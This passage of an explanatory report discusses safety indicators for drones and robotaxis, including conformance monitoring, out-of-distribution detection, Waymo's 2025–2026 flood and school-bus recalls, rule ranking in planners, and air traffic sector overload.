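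The plan becomes contingent when the drone can no longer follow it, for instance because the operator has lost control. The plan also becomes contingent automatically if the drone stays nonconforming for too long. A contingent flight can't return to normal and can only end.

In either state, the supplier adds volumes showing where the drone may now go. These might be a small box beside the route for a brief detour, or everywhere the remaining battery could take a drone that is out of control. The suppliers of nearby operators receive these volumes and can ask for the drone's position, if it is still known. They have to plan new flights around the volumes. An operator whose drone is already in the way decides for itself whether to reroute it.

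The European rules are similar but less detailed. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2021/664* covers U-space, which is airspace that a country has set aside for drones using digital traffic services. When a service provider accepts a flight, it tells the operator how far the drone may deviate from the plan. If the drone goes further, the conformance monitoring service alerts the operator. It also alerts nearby drone operators, other service providers in the same airspace and the relevant air traffic units, all of which have to acknowledge the alert.

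Neither system guarantees that nearby operators will be told when a drone strays from its plan. Each European country decides whether to require conformance monitoring in a given U-space area, and whether to require the weather service, which supplies wind, gusts and visibility. Under F3548, live monitoring is a separate role that a supplier may choose not to perform, but without it the supplier can't mark a plan as nonconforming or contingent. The FAA's *NTAP Service Evaluation Matrix* (2024), a checklist for approving these suppliers, lists "no CMSA" (no live conformance monitoring) as a reason for a requirement not to apply.

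Suppliers that coordinate plans still have to check each operator's conformance record. After every flight, the supplier reviews a set number of recent days or flight hours, whichever includes more flights. If the operator has fallen short of the required conformance, the supplier sends it the figures. Persistent shortfalls may mean that the planned volumes are too small, that the operator has overestimated how accurately the drone flies, or that the operator's procedures are poor.

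### How rare exits have to be

Xue and colleagues also calculated how often drones can go badly off plan before advance planning stops being enough to prevent collisions. They assumed that the chance of a collision between drones is 1 in 10,000 without planning and zero when all plans are valid, and set a target of 1 in 10 million. Planning then has to be effective 99.9% of the time. With *m* flights an hour, their formula gives the highest acceptable share of flights that go off plan:

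share = 2 × [1 − 0.999^(1 ÷ (*m* × (*m* − 1)))]

The 2 is there because a drone that strays at a random moment invalidates half of its plan on average. The *m* × (*m* − 1) comes from counting every pair of flights and requiring both plans in each pair to be valid.

| Flights per hour | Acceptable share, counting pairs | Acceptable share, counting each flight once |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 1,000 |
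| 10 | 1 in 45,000 | 1 in 5,000 |
| 100 | 1 in 4.9 million | 1 in 50,000 |

The middle column follows the published formula, which seems too strict. It treats the pairs as independent, but one stray drone invalidates its plan for all its neighbours at once. If the condition is that all *m* plans are valid, the exponent should be 1 ÷ *m*, which gives the last column. With either exponent, a rate of exits that is acceptable on a quiet route can become unacceptable when traffic grows, even if each drone flies as well as before. An operator should review its threshold whenever traffic increases.

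Under the model's assumptions, an extra buffer between plans handles the brief exits allowed by the 95% level, and live monitoring, where it exists, warns everyone instantly and they avoid the stray drone without delay. But a drone flying at 15 m/s covers 150 m during a ten-second delay, so the time from exit to alert is also worth tracking.

### When the system does not know it has left

Departures from the operating envelope are hardest to monitor when the vehicle does not detect them. A car's camera can show water on the road but not whether it is 10 cm or 60 cm deep. A lens can fog up so gradually that the software never detects a change. Developers use three main kinds of evidence to detect such cases.

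The first is perception confidence, the score that the software attaches to each object or surface it identifies. A falling average score can be a sign of fog or a dirty lens. The score is useful only if it is calibrated, meaning that about 90% of the objects scored at 0.9 are identified correctly. Neural networks can give high scores to wrong identifications of things unlike anything in their training data, so the score can stay high when a warning is most needed.

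Disagreement between sensors can reveal an error without relying on a system's assessment of its own reliability. If the lidar, which measures distance with laser pulses, detects an obstacle where the camera shows clear road, at least one of them is wrong. Still water can also cause a disagreement because it reflects laser pulses away from the car, leaving a gap in the lidar data. But heavy rain can degrade both sensors at once, and their readings may then match and still be wrong.

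Out-of-distribution detection checks whether the present scene resembles the training data. The software might compare the network's internal description of the scene with those from training and raise an alarm if even the closest match is too different. This can catch situations that no engineer thought to list in the ODD. However, it can also raise an alarm for a harmless but unfamiliar scene, such as a carnival float parked at the kerb, and it may miss a flooded road that looks much like the thousands of wet roads in the training data.

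All three methods can produce an unmanageable number of false alarms because real exits are rare. Researchers often report a detector's false-alarm rate at the setting where it catches 95% of unfamiliar inputs. Suppose that rate is 5%, and a fleet passes through a million street blocks in a week, 20 of which are truly outside its envelope. The detector catches 19 of them and raises about 50,000 false alarms, so only 1 alarm in about 2,600 is real. Even if the developer cuts the false-alarm rate to 0.01% without missing more exits, the detector still raises about 100 false alarms along with the 19 real ones.

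The acceptable number of false alarms depends on what the alarm triggers. Saving a recording 50,000 times a week may be practical, but stopping in traffic that often would create a new danger. An operator could use a sensitive setting to save recordings and slow the car slightly, and a stricter setting that requires stronger evidence before stopping. People can then review a sample of the recordings to estimate how many real departures from the operating envelope the stricter setting misses.

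### The flooded roads of April and May 2026

Autonomous driving software can detect a hazard and still respond to it wrongly. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026) describes an empty Waymo car that came to a flooded section of a road with a 40 mph limit on 20 April 2026, detected "potentially untraversable flood water" and drove on at reduced speed. The flood swept the car into Salado Creek in San Antonio, and crews recovered it four days later, according to WPXI's *Waymo recalls 3,800 robotaxis after glitch caused vehicles to enter flooded roads* (2026).

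Waymo narrowed its ODD the same day, using weather-related controls and map changes to keep cars away from faster roads when and where flooding was more likely. Its safety board decided on 24 April to recall 3,791 driving systems. The cause is left blank in the recall report. NHTSA's *ADS Software May Allow Vehicle to Drive onto a Flooded Roadway* (2026), a letter of 11 May acknowledging the recall, describes the final remedy as still under development.

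The car had already recognised that the road might be impassable, so better out-of-distribution detection would probably not have helped. It seems to have lacked a rule requiring it to stop in that situation on a faster road. A suitable indicator would be the share of possible-flood detections after which the car drove into the water. If the safety case claimed that cars never enter water they have judged possibly impassable, a single such entry would disprove that claim. An indicator that counted only the exits recognised by the car's own ODD check could have stayed at zero.

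On 4 April, sixteen days before the car was swept away, another empty Waymo car had to be pulled from high water in San Antonio. The recall report's chronology starts on 20 April and omits this incident. The earlier incident may have differed in an important way, such as the road's speed limit, since the recall concerned only faster roads. But an operator that had counted flood entries per encounter with standing water would at least have had a reason to check other recordings for the same behaviour.

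The new limits relied on forecasts and maps, and proved insufficient a month later. During storms in Atlanta on 20 May, an empty Waymo car got stuck on a flooded road before the National Weather Service issued a flash-flood alert, according to Transport Topics' *Waymo Halts Robotaxi Service in 5 Cities Over Flood Risk*. The Washington Times (2026) reported that several cars had trouble with flood water there, and quoted a passenger who said her car hit a pool of water without slowing as much as she expected. Waymo suspended service in Atlanta, Austin, Dallas and Houston. It had already stopped carrying passengers in San Antonio, although Texas Public Radio's *Waymo recalls almost 3,800 robotaxis after flooding incident in San Antonio* (2026) reported that its cars were still driving there without passengers.

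A weather alert gives the operator time to act only if it arrives before the road floods. The operator can test this by checking its recordings of flooded roads for whether an alert was in force when the car arrived, and how long it had been in force. If a third had no alert, the operator needs a faster source, such as live rainfall radar or reports from the first car to detect water. It could also restrict flood-prone roads as soon as heavy rain begins, though it would have to cancel more trips.

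Overly cautious vehicles can block traffic. *Waymo software recall issued after vehicle swept away by Texas floodwaters* (FOX 7 Austin) cites witnesses who said a Waymo car did this in Austin in early May, apparently because of water on the road, while human drivers in the next lane got through without trouble. The stop may have been right given what the car could detect. But Waymo provides over half a million trips a week, so one needless stop in every 1,000 trips would block a lane more than 500 times a week. The operator should report these stops alongside flood entries, because it can easily reduce either count by letting the other rise.

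Keeping cars away from floods also makes it harder to find out whether the software has improved, because flood entries will fall even if it hasn't. Bryant Walker Smith, a law professor who studies automated driving, told Transport Topics that Waymo needs data on flooded roads and will probably have to get it through a lot of driving, some of it manual and supervised. Until the fleet has encountered enough flooded roads under supervision, a month without a flood entry is evidence that the restrictions are working, but not strong evidence of how the cars would behave without them.

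## Traffic-rule violations and conflicts between rules

A rule violation occurs when a vehicle breaks a traffic or airspace rule that applied at that moment, as when a car drives past a stopped school bus whose red lights are flashing. This can happen even when the vehicle is well inside its operating envelope. A rule conflict occurs when the software calculates that it cannot satisfy two of its rules at once and has to rank them. In a real conflict, a robotaxi waiting at a red light may have to cross the stop line to let an ambulance through, or newly closed airspace may block the route home of a drone that has lost its radio link and has too little battery to go around. The software can also calculate a conflict where none exists, for example when the ambulance is about to turn off before it reaches the robotaxi.

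Rule violations and rule conflicts can each happen without the other. A car whose camera misreads a speed-limit sign breaks a rule without any conflict, because its software registers the car as within the limit. A car that faces a conflict and takes the lawful option commits no violation that a police officer or a bus camera could record. But its planner, the software that chooses the path and speed, can log which two rules conflicted and which one it prioritized.

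These logs can give an earlier warning than violations because conflicts are usually more common. Suppose a new release raises conflicts involving the school-bus rule from 2 to 40 per 1,000 encounters with stopped buses, and the car breaks the law in 1 conflict out of 20. Over the next 500 encounters, the operator should expect about 20 conflicts, compared with 1 under the old release. It should expect only one violation and has a better than one in three chance of seeing none.

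### Turning traffic law into something software can check

Legislators write traffic law for people, who can fill in what it leaves out. To check compliance automatically, engineers have to translate each rule into conditions on quantities that the car records. They often use temporal logic, a notation for statements about the order and timing of events. It adds operators such as "always", "eventually" and "until" to the ordinary "and", "or" and "not". The school-bus rule might become:

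always (school bus stopped with signals on → car does not pass it until signals are off)

The arrow means "implies". A program called a monitor evaluates the formula at every time step and reports any step at which the formula is false. The rule needs the "until" because a car that stops for four seconds and then drives on past the flashing lights would satisfy a rule that says only "stop".

Each term then needs a definition. "Signals on" could mean flashing red lights, an extended stop arm or either. The monitor also needs data on whether the road is divided, since many states let traffic on the far side of a divided road keep going. Words like "impede" are harder to define. An operator might decide that its car impedes another vehicle if it delays that vehicle by more than 3 seconds, compared with a simulation in which the car is absent. Violations can then be counted, but the operator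 chose the 3-second threshold, and a court could disagree with it.

Signal temporal logic, a version of temporal logic designed for measured quantities, also gives the margin by which a car kept or broke a rule. Suppose a car must stay at least 6 m from a bus while the bus's signals are on. If the car creeps forward from 9 m to 7.2 m while waiting, it has kept the rule with a margin of 1.2 m. If it creeps to 5 m, it has broken the rule, and the margin is −1 m. The operator can track shrinking margins as it would for fog or battery charge, and may notice that cars are creeping forward before any of them breaks the rule.

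If the car's software misclassifies flashing lights as off, a monitor running in the car will record the pass as lawful, so the operator also has to run the formulas on its reprocessed recordings.

### Ranking two rules

A planner that treats every rule as absolute has no acceptable option when two rules conflict. In 2019, Andrea Censi and colleagues at the driverless-car company nuTonomy proposed "rulebooks" for such conflicts. A rulebook gives each rule a violation score, which measures how badly a planned path would break it, and ranks the rules by priority, though it may leave some pairs unranked. In minimum-violation planning, the planner compares the available paths on the highest-ranked rule first and uses the next rule only to break ties.

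Consider a car that has stopped for a school bus and has two rules:

- Stay stopped while the bus's signals are on. The score is 1 if the car passes the bus and 0 if it waits.
- Do not impede a priority vehicle, such as a bus or an ambulance. The score is the predicted delay in seconds.

In reality, the bus is loading children and the car is not in its way. If the software predicts this correctly, waiting scores 0 on both rules and continuing scores 1 on the school-bus rule, so the car waits whichever rule ranks higher. If the software wrongly predicts that the bus is trying to pull out and that the car will hold it up for 12 seconds, waiting scores 0 on the school-bus rule and 12 on the priority-vehicle rule, while continuing scores 1 on the school-bus rule and 0 on the priority-vehicle rule.

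| | Correct prediction: no delay | False prediction: 12 seconds' delay |
|---|---|---|
| School-bus rule ranked higher | Car waits, no conflict | Car waits, planner logs a conflict |
| Priority-vehicle rule ranked higher | Car waits, no conflict | Car passes the bus unlawfully, planner logs a conflict |

An unlawful pass occurs only when a false prediction coincides with the wrong ranking. A fleet can therefore run for years with the wrong ranking and show no sign of it until someone changes the prediction software.

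Adding up weighted scores instead of ranking the rules can hide the same fault. If passing the school bus has a weight of 100 and each second of delay has a weight of 10, the car waits when it predicts a 9-second delay but passes the bus when it predicts an 11-second delay. An engineer who tested only short delays would wrongly conclude that the school-bus rule always takes priority over avoiding delay.

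In the bottom row of the table, every false conflict ends in a violation, so counting conflicts on the road would give no advance warning. The developer can still get a warning before deployment by replaying stored encounters through both the old and new releases in simulation. If the old release logs 3 conflicts in 2,000 recorded school-bus stops and the new one logs 140, the developer has a reason to hold back the new release, regardless of how the simulated cars then behaved.

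As with hard braking, the number of conflicts needs to be paired with a second measure, here the number of times the cars actually held up a priority vehicle. Otherwise an engineer could eliminate most conflicts by raising the delay that counts as impeding from 3 seconds to 30, and the cars would block ambulances.

### The school-bus recall of 2025

A case very like the bottom right-hand cell occurred in Waymo's fleet in the autumn of 2025. According to Waymo's account in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), the company had designed its cars not to impede priority vehicles, including public buses and school buses. In some encounters, a car that was stopped or stopping for a school bus calculated that it might be impeding that bus or another priority vehicle, and drove on to get out of the way while the bus's lights were still flashing or its stop arm was still out. The report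 does not explain how the planner represents its rules, so the two-rule example is only a simplified model of the planner.

The feature already existed, but the behaviour appeared only with a software release dated 20 August 2025, which changed how the software predicted other road users' intentions. Waymo deployed the release broadly in mid-September. On 22 September, one of its cars slowed to 5 mph for a school bus, then drove on before the bus retracted its stop arm. Nobody cited the car, but Waymo's field monitoring picked up the event, which the company later identified as the first known case. The first citation that Waymo linked to the fault came on 25 September.

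Waymo's engineers found the fault in October while analysing an increase in how often its cars passed school buses, rather than from a single event. They wrote a correction, and on 30 October the company's Field Safety Committee decided to send it out without waiting for the next scheduled release. It reached the fleet in stages between 5 and 17 November. Waymo's Safety Board decided on a recall on 2 December, after reviewing information that included how often human drivers pass school buses improperly, and the company filed it on 10 December. The recall covered 3,067 driving systems. Waymo knew of 12 citations related to the fault, dated from 25 September to 14 November, and of no collisions.

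The correction stopped the software from prioritizing not impeding others over staying stopped for a school bus. The fix Waymo describes therefore changed how the software ranks the two, although the problem began with a change to its predictions. Changing the ranking seems the right choice, because it also protects against future false predictions.

The case is a fairly encouraging example of a leading indicator. A rising rate led engineers to a software fault before anyone was hurt, and every car had the correction 56 days after the first known event. But the fleet drove about 16 million miles in those 56 days, based on the estimate of 2 million miles a week in NHTSA's *ODI Resume* (2025). Counting conflicts between the two rules, either in replays before release or in monitoring from mid-September, could have shortened that period.

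NHTSA learned of the problem from a media report about a Waymo in Atlanta on 22 September, and opened its investigation, PE25013, in response on 17 October. Waymo's first known event has the same date, but the two descriptions differ. The Atlanta car came out of a side street, stopped, and then drove round the front of the bus and down its left side, near children who were getting off. When the investigation opened, NHTSA had one incident on file and none reported by the manufacturer. Its standing order requires reports only of crashes. The agency inferred from the fleet's mileage that other incidents had probably happened already.

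### What happened after the fix

The Austin Independent School District listed 19 incidents in a letter that the head of NHTSA's defects office cited in an email to Waymo on 24 November (Topka, 2025, *School Bus Follow Up Austin*). In one of them, the car drove past a stopped school bus while a student who had just crossed in front of the car was still in the road, according to WBHM's *Waymo will recall software after its self-driving cars passed stopped school buses*.

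The district and Waymo disagreed about whether the fix had worked. Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* reports that Waymo said the update had made its cars better than human drivers around school buses, and that it refused the district's request to stop operating around schools at pick-up and drop-off times. The article also reports that the district told NHTSA of five more incidents in November, after Waymo said it had updated its software. The Washington Times (2025) reports at least three after the update. The two counts probably start from different dates, since the update took 12 days to reach every car. Counting a fix's failures requires knowing which version each car was running at the time, and only Waymo had that information.

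Austin's total rose to 20 incidents by early January, according to Campus Safety's *Waymo Issues Recall After Self-Driving Cars Pass Stopped School Buses* (2026), and to 23 by the time the NTSB opened its own investigation on 23 January, according to Education Week (2026). At least one of these had a different cause. NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026) describes a car that stopped correctly on 12 January, then passed the bus after a remote assistant wrongly told it that the bus's signals were not active. A better ranking of rules could not have prevented this, because the school-bus rule did not apply according to the information the car had been given.

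In November 2026 NHTSA opened a recall query, RQ26006, covering 2,895 vehicles, to examine whether the 2025 remedy was adequate. NHTSA said most of the incidents occurred after Waymo finished installing the remedy, according to The Straits Times' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations*. The most detailed description of the filing is a blog post, Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the* (2026), which dates the opening to 6 November. The filing lists eight citations from the Austin district, but the total number of incidents is confidential.

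Austin's public figures do not account for that majority. The district had already listed 19 of its 23 incidents within about a week of the end of the update, so most of them probably happened before the update was complete. NHTSA is presumably also counting incidents from later in 2026, from other cities or from Waymo's own records.

Waymo replied that it had improved its cars' behaviour around school buses and had received no citations since March 2026. If that is right, it is meaningful, because Austin's total rose by about two a month between late November and late January, and roughly five months of school at that pace would have added ten. But passes that no camera or officer recorded do not lead to citations, so some may have gone uncounted.

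### Measuring the rate of unlawful passes

The 12 citations came within 50 days, during which the fleet drove roughly 14 million miles. That is less than one citation per million miles, but it is better to measure the rate per encounter with a stopped bus. The August release reached most of the fleet a few weeks after schools reopened, so even with the old software, passes per mile would probably have risen in September while passes per encounter stayed about the same.

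The operator then has to calculate the rate per encounter separately for each software release. The invented numbers below show why "most incidents came after the fix" is weaker evidence than it sounds.

| Software | Encounters with stopped buses | Unlawful passes | Passes per 1,000 encounters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the faulty release | 20,000 | 4 | 0.2 |
| Faulty release | 12,000 | 24 | 2.0 |
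| After the fix | 60,000 | 30 | 0.5 |

The fix cut this fleet's rate by 75%, even though 30 of the 58 passes came after it. The faulty release was in service for only a couple of months, while the corrected software ran for much longer on a growing fleet. The rate in the table is still two and a half times what it was before the faulty release, so the fix was incomplete or a new fault had appeared. NHTSA may have equivalent figures for Waymo, but without the number of encounters, outsiders cannot tell whether the real remedy mostly worked.

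Sorting the passes by cause would also help. If 28 of the 30 later passes followed a wrong answer from a remote assistant, the ranking fix worked and the operator should examine remote assistance instead. With only a total, people would argue about the ranking.

Human drivers pass stopped school buses too, which complicates comparison with robotaxis. On 12 January, the Waymo was the first vehicle to stop, but five other vehicles passed the same bus, four of them before the Waymo did. The NTSB looked into that stop only because the Waymo passed the bus, so it does not show that people drive worse. A fair comparison needs all the stops on the same routes. Suppose a district's bus cameras record 5,000 passes by human drivers in a year and 10 by robotaxis. If robotaxis make up 0.1% of the vehicles that meet a stopped bus, they pass buses at twice the human rate. This estimate depends on the 0.1%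 figure, which the operator can help to supply from its log of encounters.

Waymo claims that its cars follow traffic rules better than human drivers do, but it has not published a violation rate that outsiders can check. Even good evidence for that claim would not show whether the latest release had made the cars worse.

Bus cameras are valuable because they do not depend on the car's software. Austin's recorded passes whether or not Waymo's monitoring had found them. Waymo linked 12 citations to the ranking fault, so at least 7 of the 19 incidents in the district's letter are not among them. Some of these may have had another cause, and some may never have led to a citation. An operator that receives such a list should check each incident against its own log and treat any that is missing as a monitoring failure, separate from the driving error. The cameras also miss some passes, because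 not every district has them and they mainly photograph vehicles alongside the bus.

### When an officer overrides the signals

A police officer directing traffic can tell a driver to stop at a green light or go through a red one. The driver must then disregard the normal rule, as Hogan points out in *Waymo Is Recalling Its Robotaxis Because They're Not Great At Dealing With*. In a rulebook, the officer's instruction ranks above the traffic light, but the software also has to keep the instruction in memory.

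Waymo recalled its software over a problem with manual traffic control on 19 November 2026, the same day as a separate recall over closed freeway lanes. Each recall appears to cover the whole fleet of 4,488 vehicles, according to *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026). The Straits Times' *Waymo recalls self-driving cars over closed freeway lanes, manual traffic control* reported that the manual traffic control recall followed a collision in which a car obeyed an officer and then temporarily lost sight of the officer. According to *Waymo Recalls Its ENTIRE Robotaxi Fleet*, on the car-enthusiast site AutoSpies, the car stopped on 8 May when an officer waved it to a stop. Cross traffic then hid the officer, the junction looked clear, and the car moved forward and collided with a vehicle coming out from behind a large obstruction.

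The "until" in the temporal-logic formula covers this situation. Once an officer has signalled stop, the car should stay stopped until the officer signals go, even if it can no longer see the officer. A monitor that checks only the current camera image would miss a violation here because the officer is out of view. A suitable leading indicator is the number of times a car moves off after losing sight of an officer whose last signal was to stop, divided by the number of times it loses sight of such an officer. The count would include the many times when nothing was coming the other way.

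The correction took much longer than the one for school buses. According to AutoSpies, Waymo began sending out updates in mid-September, four months after the crash, and The Straits Times reports that it finished on 6 November. AutoSpies attributes part of the delay in filing the recall to discussions between Waymo and NHTSA about how robotaxis should handle manual traffic control. Officers directing traffic are also much rarer than school buses, so a problem would take longer to show up in a violation rate.

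### California's notices of noncompliance

Since July 2026, California police officers who see a driverless car break a traffic rule have been able to issue a notice of autonomous vehicle noncompliance, which goes to the manufacturer. Before then, they had nobody to cite. When an officer in San Bruno stopped a Waymo with no driver for an illegal U-turn in September 2025, the department could only tell the company.

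Accounts differ on who issues the notices. Speedway Media's *Who Gets a Ticket When a Driverless Car Is Pulled Over?* (2026) names the DMV, while Asperin (2026), in *California's 'robotaxi crackdown'*, reports that the underlying law, Assembly Bill 1777, lets the police issue them. Asperin's version fits the purpose of the law better, since officers see the violations. The DMV collects the reports, and the company has to send it incident details within 72 hours, or within 24 hours in more serious cases. For a fleet in public service, these reports arrive far sooner than the quarterly reports on immobilizations, and they cover events without a crash. Koopman told Speedway Media that a fine of a few hundred dollars means little to a large technology company, but that a documented record lets the DMV act on patterns.

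A pattern in the notices may reflect how police work more than how the cars drive. Officers can spot red-light running, illegal turns and blocked junctions, but they can rarely tell that a car yielded to a pedestrian half a second late. They also patrol some districts heavily and others hardly at all. Because the procedure is new, the number of notices is likely to rise for a while as officers learn about it, even if the cars drive no worse.

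Tickets to human drivers can be used to correct partly for changes in enforcement. Suppose a city's officers write 400 red-light tickets to people in July and send 2 notices to robotaxi companies for the same offence. During a campaign in August, they write 1,200 tickets and send 5 notices. Notices rose by 150% but fell from 5 to about 4 per 1,000 human tickets, so the campaign probably explains the rise. This correction assumes that officers are as willing to stop a robotaxi as a human driver. It also needs adjusting if the fleet grew between the two months, and counts this small can vary widely by chance.

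The total number of notices issued since July does not seem to be public. Garcia (2026), in *Calif. AV Notices Reshape Crash Data Preservation, Discovery*, expects the notice process to affect how companies handle crash response, regulatory reporting and the disclosure of evidence in lawsuits. This could hinder monitoring if a company's lawyers came to see a detailed log of rule conflicts as evidence a plaintiff might request.

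The notices are probably most useful to an operator as another outside check on its own rule monitors, alongside the bus cameras. Each event the monitors missed points to a badly formalised rule or to something the operator's cars did not detect.

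## Overload of airspace sectors and remote-operations centres

Overload occurs when vehicles all behave correctly but the people or services they share run out of capacity. For example, a robotaxi may be designed to stop at a dead traffic light and ask a remote assistant whether it can cross. If 200 cars ask within a few minutes, most will sit in the road until an assistant is free. A monitor that checks one car at a time would find no fault. Air traffic managers have measured overload for decades, so most of the established methods for measuring it come from crewed aviation.

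### Counting the aircraft in a sector

Traffic managers use two basic counts. The entry count is the number of flights that enter a sector in a given period, usually an hour. The occupancy count is the number inside the sector at one time, which *Occupancy Peak Estimation from Sector Geometry* describes as usually recalculated every minute. The two are related:

average occupancy = entries per minute × average minutes in the sector

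If 80 flights enter a sector between 10:00 and 11:00 and each stays for 9 minutes, the average occupancy is 80 ÷ 60 × 9, or 12 aircraft. If 32 of those flights enter between 10:15 and 10:30, about 19 aircraft will be in the sector at 10:30, but the hourly count will still be 80.

One remedy is to set the hourly limit low enough to allow for bunching. *Methods to Describe Sector Capacity* gives the example of a sector that can handle 45 evenly spaced flights an hour but is limited to 38 for this reason. The lower limit wastes capacity when traffic is smooth, and unusually heavy bunching can still overload the controllers.

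The FAA compares predicted occupancy with a threshold called the Monitor Alert Parameter (MAP). For many years it set the threshold at about five-thirds of the average number of minutes that flights spent in the sector. *Section 8. Monitor Alert Parameter* (FAA, 2014) lists thresholds of 10 aircraft for 6 minutes and 15 for 9 minutes, with a maximum of 18. *Sector Workload Model for Benefits Analysis and Convective Weather Capacity Prediction* (Welch, Cho and colleagues, 2013) shows that this rule is equivalent to assuming that each flight requires 36 seconds of controller work as it passes from one sector to the next. If flights stay for 9 minutes (540 seconds), 15 of them fill all the controllers' time. The sector in the example would therefore have a threshold of 15, and the predicted 19 would set off an alert.

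The FAA's *Method for Calculating Monitor Alert Parameters* (2018) replaced the five-thirds rule for setting alert thresholds with a model of controllers' workload, because flight time alone ignored differences in complexity between sectors. The old rule is still useful for a rough estimate. The FAA's current rules, in *Section 9. Monitor Alert Parameter*, allow managers to lower a threshold during a storm or an equipment failure. The FAA recommends looking 1.5 to 2.5 hours ahead, which leaves time to act before the traffic arrives.

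Managers should treat an alert as a reason to look more closely at a sector, since it does not mean that the sector is unsafe. Gilbo, Smith and McKinney (2014) explain in *A New Approach to Monitoring and Alerting Congestion in Airspace Sectors* that the FAA's software predicted a sector's traffic minute by minute but declared alerts for 15-minute intervals, so one busy minute could put a whole interval on alert. The 2014 order advised managers to intervene mainly when traffic would stay at or above the threshold for more than about 5 minutes.

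The FAA also has a procedure for recurring alerts. If the same sector overloads at the same time every day, the local facility must analyse the cause and may recommend redesigning the sector or spreading out the traffic. If it cannot fix the problem, it passes the case to a regional office, which has 60 days to draft an action plan. A robotaxi company could use the same procedure for a queue that grows every Friday evening.

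European managers use occupancy in a similar way. EUROCONTROL, the agency that coordinates air traffic across Europe, distinguishes a sustained occupancy value, which controllers can handle for some time and traffic may exceed only briefly, from a higher peak value. The local flow manager checks the forecast for hotspots, which are places and periods with too much expected traffic. On finding one, the manager assesses how complex the traffic will be, agrees on a measure with the affected control centres and airlines, and watches whether the forecast falls. The ATM Master Plan's *Short Term ATFCM Measures (STAM)* presents this as a replacement for rigidly applying standard capacity limits. The aim is to move a few flights shortly before the peak instead of delaying every flight planned through the sector.

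### Why the same count can mean different amounts of work

Twelve aircraft flying level along parallel routes need little attention. Twelve that are climbing, descending and crossing each other's paths may need nearly all of it. Welch and colleagues' full model separates the controllers' work into four parts:

*G* = *B* + *N* × *h* ÷ *T* + *N* × *r* ÷ *P* + *k* × *N*² ÷ *Q*

*G* is the share of the controllers' time that is occupied, and *N* is the number of aircraft. *B* is background work that does not depend on traffic. The second term is the work of passing flights between sectors, where *h* is the time this takes per flight and *T* is how long each flight stays in the sector. The third is routine monitoring, which takes *r* seconds per aircraft every *P* seconds. The last is the work of preventing conflicts, which grows with the square of the traffic because each aircraft could conflict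 with all the others. This work decreases as the sector's volume *Q* increases, and the factor *k* rises when more flights change altitude.

The researchers set *B* at 10% and *P* at 600 seconds, and fitted values of 14 seconds for *h* and 9 seconds for *r*. If flights stay 9 minutes, each aircraft adds about 4% to the workload, not counting work on conflicts. Suppose preventing conflicts among 12 aircraft takes another 7% of the controllers' time in simple traffic and three times as much in complex traffic.

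| Aircraft in the sector | Controllers' time occupied, simple traffic | Controllers' time occupied, complex traffic |
|---|---|---|
| 12 | 66% | 80% |
| 15 | 82% | 104% |

Fifteen aircraft are manageable in one case and impossible in the other, so no single count can be the right threshold for both.

Welch and colleagues found that the old rule overestimated capacity in small sectors, where conflicts create most of the workload, and in large ones, where monitoring does. They fitted their own model to the highest traffic counts of 2007, but several combinations of parameters matched almost equally well, so the model is also somewhat uncertain. Those counts also show how much traffic the controllers handled on busy days, which may be more or less than they could handle safely.

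Dynamic density, which Laudeman and colleagues at NASA proposed in 1998, measures complexity more directly. It starts with the number of aircraft and adds weighted terms for how many are turning, changing speed or changing altitude, how close they are to each other, and how many conflicts software predicts. It can therefore rise while the count stays the same. It is harder to use as a leading indicator because it needs more detailed forecasts. Software can predict fairly well how many flights will be in a sector an hour from now, but it is much harder to predict which of them will be turning to avoid a storm. The weights may also need refitting for each control centre.

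### What managers do about an overload

In the example, no more than 25 flights can enter during the busy quarter of an hour if occupancy is to stay at 15. Managers have to deal with the other 7, and they might try these measures in order:

1. **Level capping** keeps some flights below the sector. It suits short flights that were going to climb into the sector only briefly, though they burn more fuel at lower altitude.
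2. **Rerouting** sends flights around the sector. Managers have to check the neighbouring sectors first, or they will only move the overload.
3. **Splitting the sector** gives part of it to another team of controllers, if one is available.
4. **Delaying departures** holds flights on the ground until the peak has passed. It is no help with flights that are already in the air.

The capacity gained by splitting a sector depends on how managers split it. If they cut it down the middle and every flight crosses both halves, each flight spends only 4.5 minutes in each half. Under the old rule, each half could then hold 7 or 8 aircraft, so the total would hardly change. If they split it by altitude and each flight stays in one layer, each layer can hold 15. Similarly, an operator that adds a second remote-operations team may gain little capacity if every request has to pass through both teams.

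### The flight reductions of November 2025

Capacity can also fall while traffic stays the same. Air traffic controllers in the United States worked without pay during the government shutdown that began on 1 October 2025, and staff shortages worsened as it continued. On 5 November the FAA announced that it would cut flights at 40 busy airports. The cuts started at 4% on 7 November and rose to 6% on 11 November. They were due to reach 10% on 14 November, but the FAA held them at 6% when the shutdown ended on 12 November. It reduced them to 3% on 15 November and lifted them on 17 November.

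The US Department of Transportation's main staffing figure was the number of "staffing triggers", which occur when a facility has too few controllers and has to change how it handles traffic. The number fell from 81 on 8 November to 1 on 16 November. Transportation Secretary Sean Duffy also cited aircraft flying too close together, more runway incursions and pilots' concerns about controllers' responses. The department did not publish the data behind those claims when it ordered the flight cuts, so outsiders could not tell whether the increases were larger than chance would produce.

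Staffing triggers were a sensible leading indicator because they measured the staff shortage directly. Their decline does not show that the traffic cuts worked, since controllers were returning to normal pay at the same time. A uniform percentage cut also does not account for differences in staffing between sectors. A sector whose threshold drops from 15 to 12 aircraft for lack of staff needs a fifth less traffic at its peak, while a fully staffed sector may need no reduction.

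### Drones and air taxis without a controller

Most plans for dense drone traffic have no controller who talks to each aircraft, so controller workload does not limit the number of flights. In U-space, service providers authorise flights whose plans do not conflict, and handle flights with the same priority first come, first served. US suppliers that share plans under F3548 also check each new plan against existing ones. Neither check determines how many drones an area can safely hold. In demand and capacity balancing, managers forecast the number of flights, compare it with a limit, and move or delay some flights before take-off if the forecast exceeds the limit.

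The number of drones an area can handle depends partly on how reliably they follow their plans. Rearranging the calculation by Xue and colleagues, with each flight counted once, gives an estimate of capacity. If 1 flight in 10,000 goes badly off plan, the area can take about 20 flights an hour before advance planning stops meeting the collision target. Halving the failure rate doubles the capacity to 40. The researchers' stricter published formula, which counts pairs of flights, gives a capacity of only 5 an hour, rising to about 7 if the failure rate is halved. The model is simple, but these results show why an operator cannot set a drone limit by using a MAP value from crewed aviation.

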